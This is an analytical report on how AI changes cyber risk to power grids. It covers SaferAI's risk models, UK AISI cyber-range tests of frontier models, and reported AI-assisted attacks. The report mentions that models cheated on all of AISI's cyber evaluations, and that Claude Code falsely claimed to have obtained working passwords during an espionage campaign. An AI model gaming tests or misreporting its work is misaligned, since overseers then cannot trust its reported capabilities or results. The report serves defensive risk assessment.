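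Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose the nine attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by favouring those that have been common in the past and removing unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, whether by raising the chance of success, allowing more attacks or bringing better-defended targets within reach. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

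Six of the nine scenarios involve attacks on businesses and other organisations for their money or data, and one involves espionage by a leading state. The other two are attacks on infrastructure by OC4 groups, one grade below the top of RAND's scale, who move from a facility's IT into its OT. One of these targets a small facility and the other a large one, so comparing them helps show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets. SaferAI then estimates the yearly damage from each scenario with and without AI.

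These rules can conflict, because choosing attacks by their history favours ransomware and fraud, while attacks that AI might newly make possible have little history. The methodology paper therefore includes some novel scenarios, and gives more frequent attacks on power grids as a possible example.

The rule about realism is more questionable. The team excluded attacks on infrastructure by OC1 actors because hobby hackers generally can't carry them out. That was a reasonable reading of the record, but the project is meant to find out whether AI changes what attackers can do, and excluding amateurs assumes that AI won't make them capable of these attacks. If that assumption is wrong, none of the nine scenarios would reveal it. Applied to the 108 cases above, the rule would remove all 27 that involve amateurs.

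### Interviews and broad futures

A quicker method is to ask people who know the subject. In February 2026 Axios' *The Big One* collected the worst fears of seven former senior officials and security experts. Several named attacks on electricity and water. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worried that attackers could disable backup systems as well as cut the power. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was particularly worried about hospitals. Others thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as a single large one.

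Avin (2024), in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, explains that individual experts tend to predict badly because they have biases, each sees only part of the problem, and trends often don't continue in a straight line. He thinks workshops and other group methods can correct some of this. The seven interviews show the difficulty. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale was coming, perhaps in one year and perhaps in five. Most of the others were less definite, and a reader has no way to tell who is right.

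Interviews can still produce ideas that a grid of parameters would miss. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested that a state might cause an outage by accident. Its hackers could break into a system that supplies food or water, intending only to stay there, and then lose control of the AI agent they were using. None of the 108 cases covers such an accident, because the planner assumed every attacker wanted to cause damage.

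Broad futures describe the world in which an attack might happen. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", people remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and automated hacking overwhelms shops, logistics companies and local governments. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Canadian think tank CIGI held with the Canadian government in March 2025. Combining five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition gave 30 possible futures. The organisers chose five, preferring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

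A utility could not design its defences from these scenarios because they don't specify who attacks what. The Government Office for Science expects this and encourages departments to work out what each one would mean for their own area. The scenarios may help most with timing, since planners can use them to check whether a threat depends on further progress in AI.

In all four broad studies, AI misuse remains a risk even when progress is slow. In CIGI's "AI Stall", AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2025, and misuse is still one of the main risks. The Centre for Future Generations includes "decentralised mayhem" in the scenario where it expected AI to hit technical limits. Cyberattacks are the main danger in Kilian and colleagues' slow "Balancing Act", and security measures struggle to contain many harms in the British "Open Frontier", where progress also slows. Cyberattacks may be more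 prominent in these scenarios partly because the faster ones focus on larger dangers, such as losing control of AI. Utilities therefore have little reason to wait for better AI before preparing.

### Can such a list be complete?

The SaferAI methodology paper says its approach is designed to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model. It also says planners can't model every scenario and don't need to. The two statements are compatible only if the first means every combination of the values on the list. Multiplying the parameters produces those combinations, but it can't produce a parameter that nobody thought of. For example, the 108 cases don't distinguish an attack in mild weather from one during a winter storm. Adding that distinction would double them to 216, and there would still be other distinctions to add.

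The Government Office for Science doesn't intend its scenarios to be exhaustive, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota call theirs a starting point. Touzet and colleagues judged in 2025 that no public set of AI risk scenarios was comprehensive yet. Most covered a single type of risk and left out part of the path from an AI's abilities to the harm.

Recent attacks provide a rough test of SaferAI's list, whose two infrastructure scenarios each involve a single facility. The reported shutdown of a small British generator resembles the first, though the attackers may have been less capable than OC4. The simultaneous attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms fits neither very well. The number of sites hit at once matters because a grid's reserve can cover the loss of a few small ones. Three hundred attacks spread over a year might never cut off a customer, but they might cause a blackout if they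 all came within a minute. Venezuela fits even less well, since any cyberattack there was part of a military raid that may also have damaged substations.

Thapa and colleagues argue that listing attacks by type leaves a different kind of gap. In their example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults, and an attacker corrupts an information source the assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and a tired, rushed operator accepts it. A conventional list would put parts of this event under data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and deception of staff, even though the harm came from the combination. They suggest organising the analysis around recurring mechanisms instead, such as how a failure spreads between systems and how people lose effective control. This makes unfamiliar combinations easier to notice, but it doesn't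 tell a planner which attacks to study first.

A list can also mislead people about the attacks that are on it. Kilian and colleagues mention the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they come easily to mind. A detailed story comes to mind easily, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario contains five independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8⁵). The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios and decided against it, and the Government Office for Science also gives none. Omitting likelihoods avoids false precision but leaves readers to supply their own, which are probably influenced by the story they remember best.

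Attackers can also respond to the list, since a hostile state can read a published plan and look for what is missing. If a country protects its large power stations and neglects its small ones, the small ones become more attractive targets.

These objections would be decisive if a list had to name every attack, but SaferAI asks only that its scenarios represent a large enough part of the risk. A grid planner could sensibly apply that standard by including one example of each kind of attack that calls for a different defence. If an attacker switches from a power station to a water plant, the list may not need a new example, because practice in running equipment by hand would help in both cases. Vividness also does less harm when planners use a scenario to represent a group of attacks rather than to predict a particular one.

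By this standard, some gaps in SaferAI's nine scenarios still matter, because the scenarios would not lead a planner to two measures that may be needed. Simultaneous attacks on many small sites may require minimum security rules for owners who currently have few legal duties. An accidental outage may require a quick way for governments to talk to each other before one retaliates.

The standard is also hard to apply, because planners often can't tell whether two attacks need different defences until they have studied both. War games may help, since a person playing the attacker can try something that isn't on the list. An easier check is to ask, for each new attack someone suggests, whether a measure already in the plan would stop it or limit the damage. If the answer is no for several suggestions in a row, the planner has probably left out a parameter.

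## How is an attack scenario turned into a risk estimate?

After choosing which attacks to study, a planner needs to know how serious each one is. In December 2025, SaferAI published estimates of the yearly dollar cost of each of its nine scenarios, with and without AI. The two that involve infrastructure are both attacks on American electricity utilities.

The method has six steps: choosing the scenarios, building a model of each, estimating the risk without AI, picking tests that indicate how capable an AI is, estimating how an AI at each level would change the risk, and combining the estimates into a total.

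### The formula

Every model uses the same formula:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

An actor here is a whole group, such as a criminal gang or a state hacking unit. Murray and colleagues base the steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They include a step only if the whole attack would fail when that step fails.

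Suppose four groups each try to attack a country's grid once every two years. An attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack does $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5⁵ × $2 billion = $125 million a year.

Now suppose AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60%. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078, the expected harm rises to about $311 million. This is about 2.5 times the earlier figure, because a modest improvement at each step compounds over five steps. Defenders can also use this multiplication, since halving the attacker's chance of success at any one step halves the expected harm.

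The $125 million of annual damage is an average that no actual year would match. On these figures, an attack succeeds about once in 16 years without AI, or once in six and a half years with it, and causes $2 billion of damage each time. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount, which would probably be more useful to a grid operator than the average.

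### The baseline

Murray and colleagues publish their full calculation for one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people hold small and medium-sized firms to ransom. They estimate that without AI there would be 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. That comes to $102 million of damage a year.

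These numbers involve a lot of guesswork. The team got the figure of 10 gangs by starting with about 700 ransomware groups and multiplying by rough shares, such as the share with about ten members and the share that attacks firms of this size. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400. They chose 200 because they gave most weight to the lowest figure, which was based on how much work a gang could physically do.

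The modelers could compare their ransomware estimate with real payments. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. Nobody can check a grid model this way, because the United States has never had a large-scale breach of its grid.

### Linking AI test scores to risk

To bring AI into the formula, SaferAI needed a measure of how capable an AI is. It reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, the set of competition tasks that forecasters had underestimated, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team then asked experts to estimate each factor in the formula again, assuming the attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

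SaferAI had to order the tasks by difficulty, which was hard because AI systems can solve difficult tasks while failing easier ones. An OpenAI agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the closest total that doesn't exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

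The benchmarks are also poorly suited to estimating some factors. For instance, the team used Cybench to estimate how large a ransom attackers could get, while conceding that probably neither benchmark was very relevant to ransom size.

### Real and simulated experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine accepted. For each factor and level of AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They estimated only the ransomware scenario, because it alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

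Besides giving different numbers, the experts disagreed about whether AI would bring new gangs into ransomware. Some thought it would, while others replied that the main barrier wasn't technical, because newcomers need an established operator to accept them. The task also seemed to confuse some experts. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

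For the other eight scenarios, including both attacks on the grid, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different professional backgrounds, such as network defence and malware analysis, and give the same kinds of estimate. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team compared the simulated experts with the human experts on the ransomware scenario, which both groups had estimated. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

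This is a serious problem for the grid models, because three of the formula's four factors are quantities. If the simulated experts were 30% too low on all three, the total would be about a third of the correct value (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If they were 70% too low, it would be less than a thirtieth. But the human experts may be the ones who were wrong, and Murray and colleagues don't treat the human answers as the truth.

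### Combining the estimates

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. The network starts with the benchmark scores, which have arrows to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the other factors. Entering a particular AI's scores changes these estimates, and therefore the total.

Because the experts gave ranges, the total is also a range, which the team estimated with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together, then repeats the process many thousands of times. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so the final range includes the case in which the pessimist is right about every factor.

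For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely total of $103 million a year. The middle 90% of the results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

When a range is lopsided, its average can differ from the best guess. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the damage in the invented grid attack is most likely $2 billion but could be as low as $1 billion or as high as $9 billion. The average is then $3 billion, and using it instead of the best guess raises the expected harm without AI from $125 million to about $188 million a year.

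### The two attacks on the grid

In both grid scenarios, a state group (OC4) moves from a utility's IT network into its operational technology (OT) and waits for an international crisis before causing an outage. The attackers want to do real damage without provoking all-out retaliation.

| | Regional utility | Multi-state utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
| Yearly revenue | $1 billion to $2 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion |
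| Defences | "Compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality" | Stronger, but uneven |
| Who loses power | Tens of thousands of customers, for hours or days | About 1 million customers |
| Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 | Higher than without AI | Higher than without AI |
| Expected harm if AI solves both benchmarks | Higher again | Higher again |
| Number of attackers as AI improves | Grows less | Grows more, especially beyond the AI of late 2025 |
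| Successful attacks per year as AI improves | Grow more | Grow less |

Murray and colleagues present the grid results in charts and comments, without a table of dollar values, so the comparisons are more informative than the amounts. In both models, AI also raises the chance of a successful attack. For the large utility, according to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 could not yet help meaningfully with the most sophisticated part of the break-in, but an AI able to solve both benchmarks probably could.

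The evidence on whether AI brings better defended targets within reach is mixed. As AI improves, more groups try to attack the large utility, which suggests that AI does, but successful attacks grow faster at the small utility. A plausible explanation is that AI encourages more groups to try the harder target, but the target's defences still stop most of them. The team says it would need to model this more directly to be sure.

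Both scenarios are regional blackouts, and neither, as described, includes a cascading failure. The larger one cuts off about four times as many customers as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, but only a small fraction of the number in the Lloyd's scenario, where 93 million people lose power. The models are therefore better suited to judging whether AI makes a serious regional attack more likely than to estimating the cost of a national blackout.

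### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Expected harm fell in the two exceptions, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented grid attack, suppose a simulated expert kept the best guess of $2 billion but gave a range of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The average damage would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion, and the expected harm by a third,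 even though the expert had not concluded that AI makes the attack less damaging.

The team also measured how much each factor contributed to the change. Since the factors multiply, it compared the logarithms of their increases. For example, if AI multiplied the chance of success by 2.5 and the number of attempts by 1.2, the chance of success would account for ln 2.5 / (ln 2.5 + ln 1.2), or about 83%, of the increase.

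The most important factor varied by scenario. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, partly because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to raise the risk of getting caught. If this variation holds up, defenders can't rely on one remedy. For example, a measure that keeps newcomers out would do little in a scenario where AI mainly makes existing groups more effective.

### Can the grid estimates be trusted?

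The number of attempts is probably the weakest part of the grid models. A ransomware gang attacks as often as it profitably can, so an AI that saves it time may well lead to more attacks. But a state that is waiting for a crisis attacks when its leaders decide to. If restraint explains why no state has yet blacked out part of the United States, the number of attempts depends mainly on politics. A single war could raise that number more than any improvement in AI, and the increase couldn't be predicted from benchmark scores.

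Attacks that don't happen today pose a related difficulty. If no amateurs attack power grids, the baseline for amateurs is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this and say that estimating a new kind of attack requires a different approach.

The steps of an attack also depend on one another. In the invented example, suppose each step succeeds 70% of the time against the weaker half of utilities and 30% of the time against the stronger half. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but the chance that all five succeed is (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2, or about 8.5%, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent. The expected harm is then $341 million a year instead of $125 million, a bigger increase than the one from AI in the original example.

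SaferAI tries to deal with this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given that the attacker has got through the one before. This works in principle, because an attacker who has passed four steps has probably found a weak utility. But to answer correctly, an expert would have to start at 50% for the first step and rise gradually to about 69% for the fifth, which few people could do by intuition. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to ignore such dependence.

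Replacing the simulated experts with real grid specialists might not narrow the range much. Carnegie Mellon researchers asked 18 experts in grid cybersecurity about four kinds of attack, and their estimates of both likelihood and impact varied widely. For many estimates, the experts' average confidence was below 25%.

Some of that disagreement may come from asking about grids in general. A trial tool from NREL, an American national laboratory, instead used information about a particular electricity system to estimate the future cyber risk of grids with a lot of renewable energy. NREL's experts supplied baseline probabilities, while the system's planners described the conditions they expected and how much avoiding each kind of damage would be worth to them. This split seems sensible because a utility's planners know things about their own equipment that no outside expert does. The baseline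 probabilities remain a problem because they still come from experts' judgement.

The SaferAI models also hold defences constant, because the team thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. But utilities would surely respond over several years, so the estimates for more capable AI may be too high.

The results are also dated. "Current AI" in the study means the systems of autumn 2025, when the best Cybench score the team used was 55%. Newer models are too capable for these benchmarks to measure well, so the results for an AI that solves every task are now more relevant. But those results are the same whether the AI barely solves the hardest task or is far more capable. Estimating the effect of further progress would require harder tests and a new round of estimates.

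Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results are good enough to show which risks are larger and whether they are rising or falling. That is reasonable for the broad finding that AI raises the risk in most scenarios. It is less convincing for comparisons between scenarios, because the width of a simulated expert's range can be enough to turn an estimated increase in risk into a decrease.

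### Why publish uncertain numbers?

They reply to such criticism that explicit numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware model, for example, the team estimated the number of gangs by assuming that 40% of them both steal and encrypt their victims' data, while admitting that its sources were unclear. A critic who believes the figure is 80% can double the total and explain why. If the team had written only that the risk was "significant", the same critic might have agreed and never noticed the difference.

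One could instead ask experts to estimate the total yearly damage directly. This would avoid multiplying several errors together, and the experts could use everything they knew about an AI, not just two test scores. The estimate might be more accurate, but other people would find it much harder to correct because they couldn't see which assumption produced it.

Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that events can prove a numerical estimate wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and damage stays the same, its makers know they have to revise it. This should work for ransomware, which happens constantly, but it works poorly for the grid because even a long period without a successful attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. In the invented example, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 53% without AI and still 20% with it.

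The early history of nuclear risk assessment gives some support to SaferAI's position. The first comprehensive American study of the probability of reactor accidents, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for parts of it. But the study had found that small faults contributed a large share of the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with faults of that kind.

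### Estimates and "if-then" rules

AI companies mostly manage risk through capability thresholds, often called "if-then" rules. SaferAI mainly objects that these rules measure what an AI can do but not the harm that might result. A company can therefore follow its rule without knowing how much its precautions reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, but say the formula could include the chance that they get it. In the invented example, if safeguards kept two of the four groups from using AI, expected harm would fall by $93 million a year, from $311 million to $218 million. If the utility instead halved the damage from an attack by learning to run its equipment by hand, expected harm would fall by about $156 million a year. The estimate shows that the second measure is worth more, which an "if-then" rule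 about the AI could not do.

Such comparisons need numbers that nobody yet has for the grid. A company can apply an "if-then" rule as soon as it has tested a model, without anyone having to count hostile states or guess how often they will attack. That is a considerable advantage as long as estimates of expected harm can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. American aviation rules, for example, require that any failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the models, and regulators could compare the results to limits set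 in advance. Someone would still have to decide how much expected damage those limits should allow.

Firm guarantees may be harder to apply to AI than risk estimates. Engineers can guarantee the safety of an aircraft or a reactor because they designed its parts and know how each one works. An AI model gets its abilities from training, and its developers can't yet explain its behaviour well enough to guarantee that it will never help with an attack.

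## How much does AI now add to what attackers can do?

The strongest AI models can now take over a well-secured office network without human help. In April 2026, the best models at the time had only just managed to take over a weakly defended one. Attackers also use AI, often cheaper and weaker models, to attempt more intrusions than before. But no public evidence shows that AI has helped anyone black out a city, and tests so far leave it unclear whether it could.

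### Tests on simulated networks

The most informative tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human professional roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The following month, a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

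AISI also spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security is far stronger, and nobody planted a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

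AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while an older one never did. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
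|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeded in all twelve attempts might still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even that rate would be a large change from failing every time.

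AISI gave the models an objective but no hints about how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal, and both models did something close to this on Zero Energy.

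AISI also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which would make the length grow nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold.

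The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown even faster than one doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. At that rate, reaching eight hours would have taken almost two years. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing every AISI task of eight hours or more. The exact pace is uncertain because there were only six such tasks and the institute had few human completion times for comparison. A larger problem is that the tasks are now too easy to measure what the best models can do.

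*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. SaferAI had the same trouble ordering its tasks by difficulty, which suggests that people are still poor at guessing what AI will find difficult.

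Cheating is another reason for caution about all such scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a mistake in the test may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. However, much of hacking is finding ways in that the designers overlooked.

### How close were the tests to a real attack?

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. Security software ran on the simulated machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside, although they still had no passwords.

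Other features of the network probably made it harder to attack. It was small, with none of the forgotten old machines that many companies have and no staff to deceive. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it may have been more secure than many real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI expects the models would do better with a bigger budget or a person steering them.

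The missing security team may matter most for a power company. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. A large utility whose staff monitor its network overnight would have many chances to notice the attack, while a small rural utility with a single IT worker might have none.

AISI did not compare human attackers with and without the models, so it did not measure uplift. But amateurs would probably gain a lot from a model this capable if they could get it without its safeguards. SaferAI's decision to leave amateurs out of its infrastructure scenarios is now harder to justify, at least for the IT part of an attack.

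### Does any test cover physical equipment?

Despite its name, Zero Energy is an office network, and the goal was to gain an administrator's account. AISI has another range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on it because it got stuck in the IT part and never reached the industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

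This is the best public evidence that AI can carry an attack from IT into OT, but it is limited. The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The attack began inside the network, and AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders at the time. A simulated plant also does only what its designers programmed, while a real one has its own mix of old and new equipment, relays that act without waiting for the control system, and operators who may notice a problem and take over by hand.

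A 30% success rate would still be worrying if an attacker could try many plants. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that fails at one plant may fail at similar ones for the same reason. One success at a small plant wouldn't cause a blackout, because the grid's reserve would cover the loss.

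### What attackers have done with AI

Unlike the tests, reports of real attacks describe attacks on real networks with real defenders, but it's often unclear what the AI did.

The clearest early case was espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. The AI also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

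The warning most relevant to the grid came on 19 August 2026, when the American agency CISA said that hackers were using AI-generated code to attack devices common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants. CISA did not name the attackers, but experts thought the group suspected of shutting down the small British power station was a reasonably likely culprit. It is unclear from the warning whether the attackers could have written the code themselves.

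Cyberattacks hit more than 100 American water facilities in July, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The newsletter also cites an argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that AI makes these facilities more attractive targets. Each one serves a small area, so attacking it was hardly worth a skilled person's time, and attacking hundreds would have taken far too long. Attackers can now use AI to automate much of the work and target many facilities in parallel.

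The argument is plausible, and the July attacks seem to fit it. But the newsletter gives no evidence that the attackers used AI, and hackers were using ordinary scripts to attack many identical devices long before AI could help. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* describes a more destructive case from October, when hackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets and some units rose above 50°C. The attack caused physical damage at several sites, but the article mentions no role for AI.

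There is better evidence that AI lets existing groups do more. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The hackers mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that was weaker than its rivals but cheap and less likely to refuse requests. Some groups also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT.

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build such systems themselves. They could combine free security-testing software, which directs a team of AI agents to look for weaknesses, with a cheap open-weight model or illegally resold access to a closed one. In its 24 November assessment, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, some of which took services offline or breached systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used Artex,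 the best-known of these tools, in an October break-in at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The scale is harder to judge. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Publicity may explain some of that increase, since organisations that have just read about AI attacks are more likely to recognise and report one. The security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running these tools, but some may belong to the testers the software was made for.

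Britain's most serious recent case is an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled". That could mean AI ran the whole operation or only that it wrote a convincing email.

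### Which parts of an attack does AI speed up?

The evidence that AI adds to what attackers can do is strong for work that happens on a computer and can easily be repeated until it succeeds, but much weaker for work that depends on one particular site.

| Part of an attack | Best evidence that AI helps | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | Whether the skill extends to old industrial equipment |
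| Writing code | The August warning about industrial devices | Whether the attackers needed the help |
| Taking over an office network | AISI's results on Zero Energy | Whether a security team would have stopped it |
| Running many intrusions at once | The doubling of attacks by Chinese groups | How many of the extra attacks did serious harm |
| Understanding and misusing a plant's equipment | AISI's results on Cooling Tower | Whether a simulation resembles a real plant |
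| Choosing the moment to attack | None | Whether AI has any bearing on it |

To cause a long blackout, an attacker has to know what each controller operates, which protective devices work independently of it, and how the staff will respond. Some of this is in manuals that an AI model may have been trained on, but much of it is in a utility's own drawings and settings or known to its engineers. AI might help an intruder understand stolen documents faster, but the intruder still has to steal them. Even experienced attackers get these details wrong. In 2016, Sandworm had already got into the control systems when it apparently tried to damage a Ukrainian substation, but the attempt failed.

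Access can also be a physical problem, because an AI on the internet can't reach a device with no outside connection unless a person carries something in or the utility makes a mistake. The timing of attacks depends partly on politics. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

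Most of the evidence from real attacks concerns one factor in SaferAI's formula, the number of attempts. The autumn campaigns suggest that SaferAI's simulated experts, who expected frequent attackers to get caught, may have underestimated this factor for small, poorly defended targets, because a gang attempting a thousand intrusions loses little when one is detected. The experts' reasoning is more convincing for a state group hiding inside a large utility, where one mistake could expose years of work.

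### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new. Examples in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* include leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. Human attackers also get in by familiar routes. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, which include phishing and the misuse of genuine accounts.

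The attacks are also easier to detect, because an AI agent that tries everything leaves more traces than a careful person would. The NCSC recommends decoys that no genuine user would open, because an agent that opens one sets off an alarm and wastes the attacker's time and money.

But the finding covers only attacks that came to the NCSC's attention, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. The agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. It is also generous to call attacks "preventable" when they keep succeeding because organisations have ignored the same advice for decades. Good practice may not be enough against the best models either. The NCSC helped to review Zero Energy's security design, and both Astra models still got in when nobody was there to stop them. The autumn attackers mostly had weaker models, but open-weight models trail the frontier by only months.

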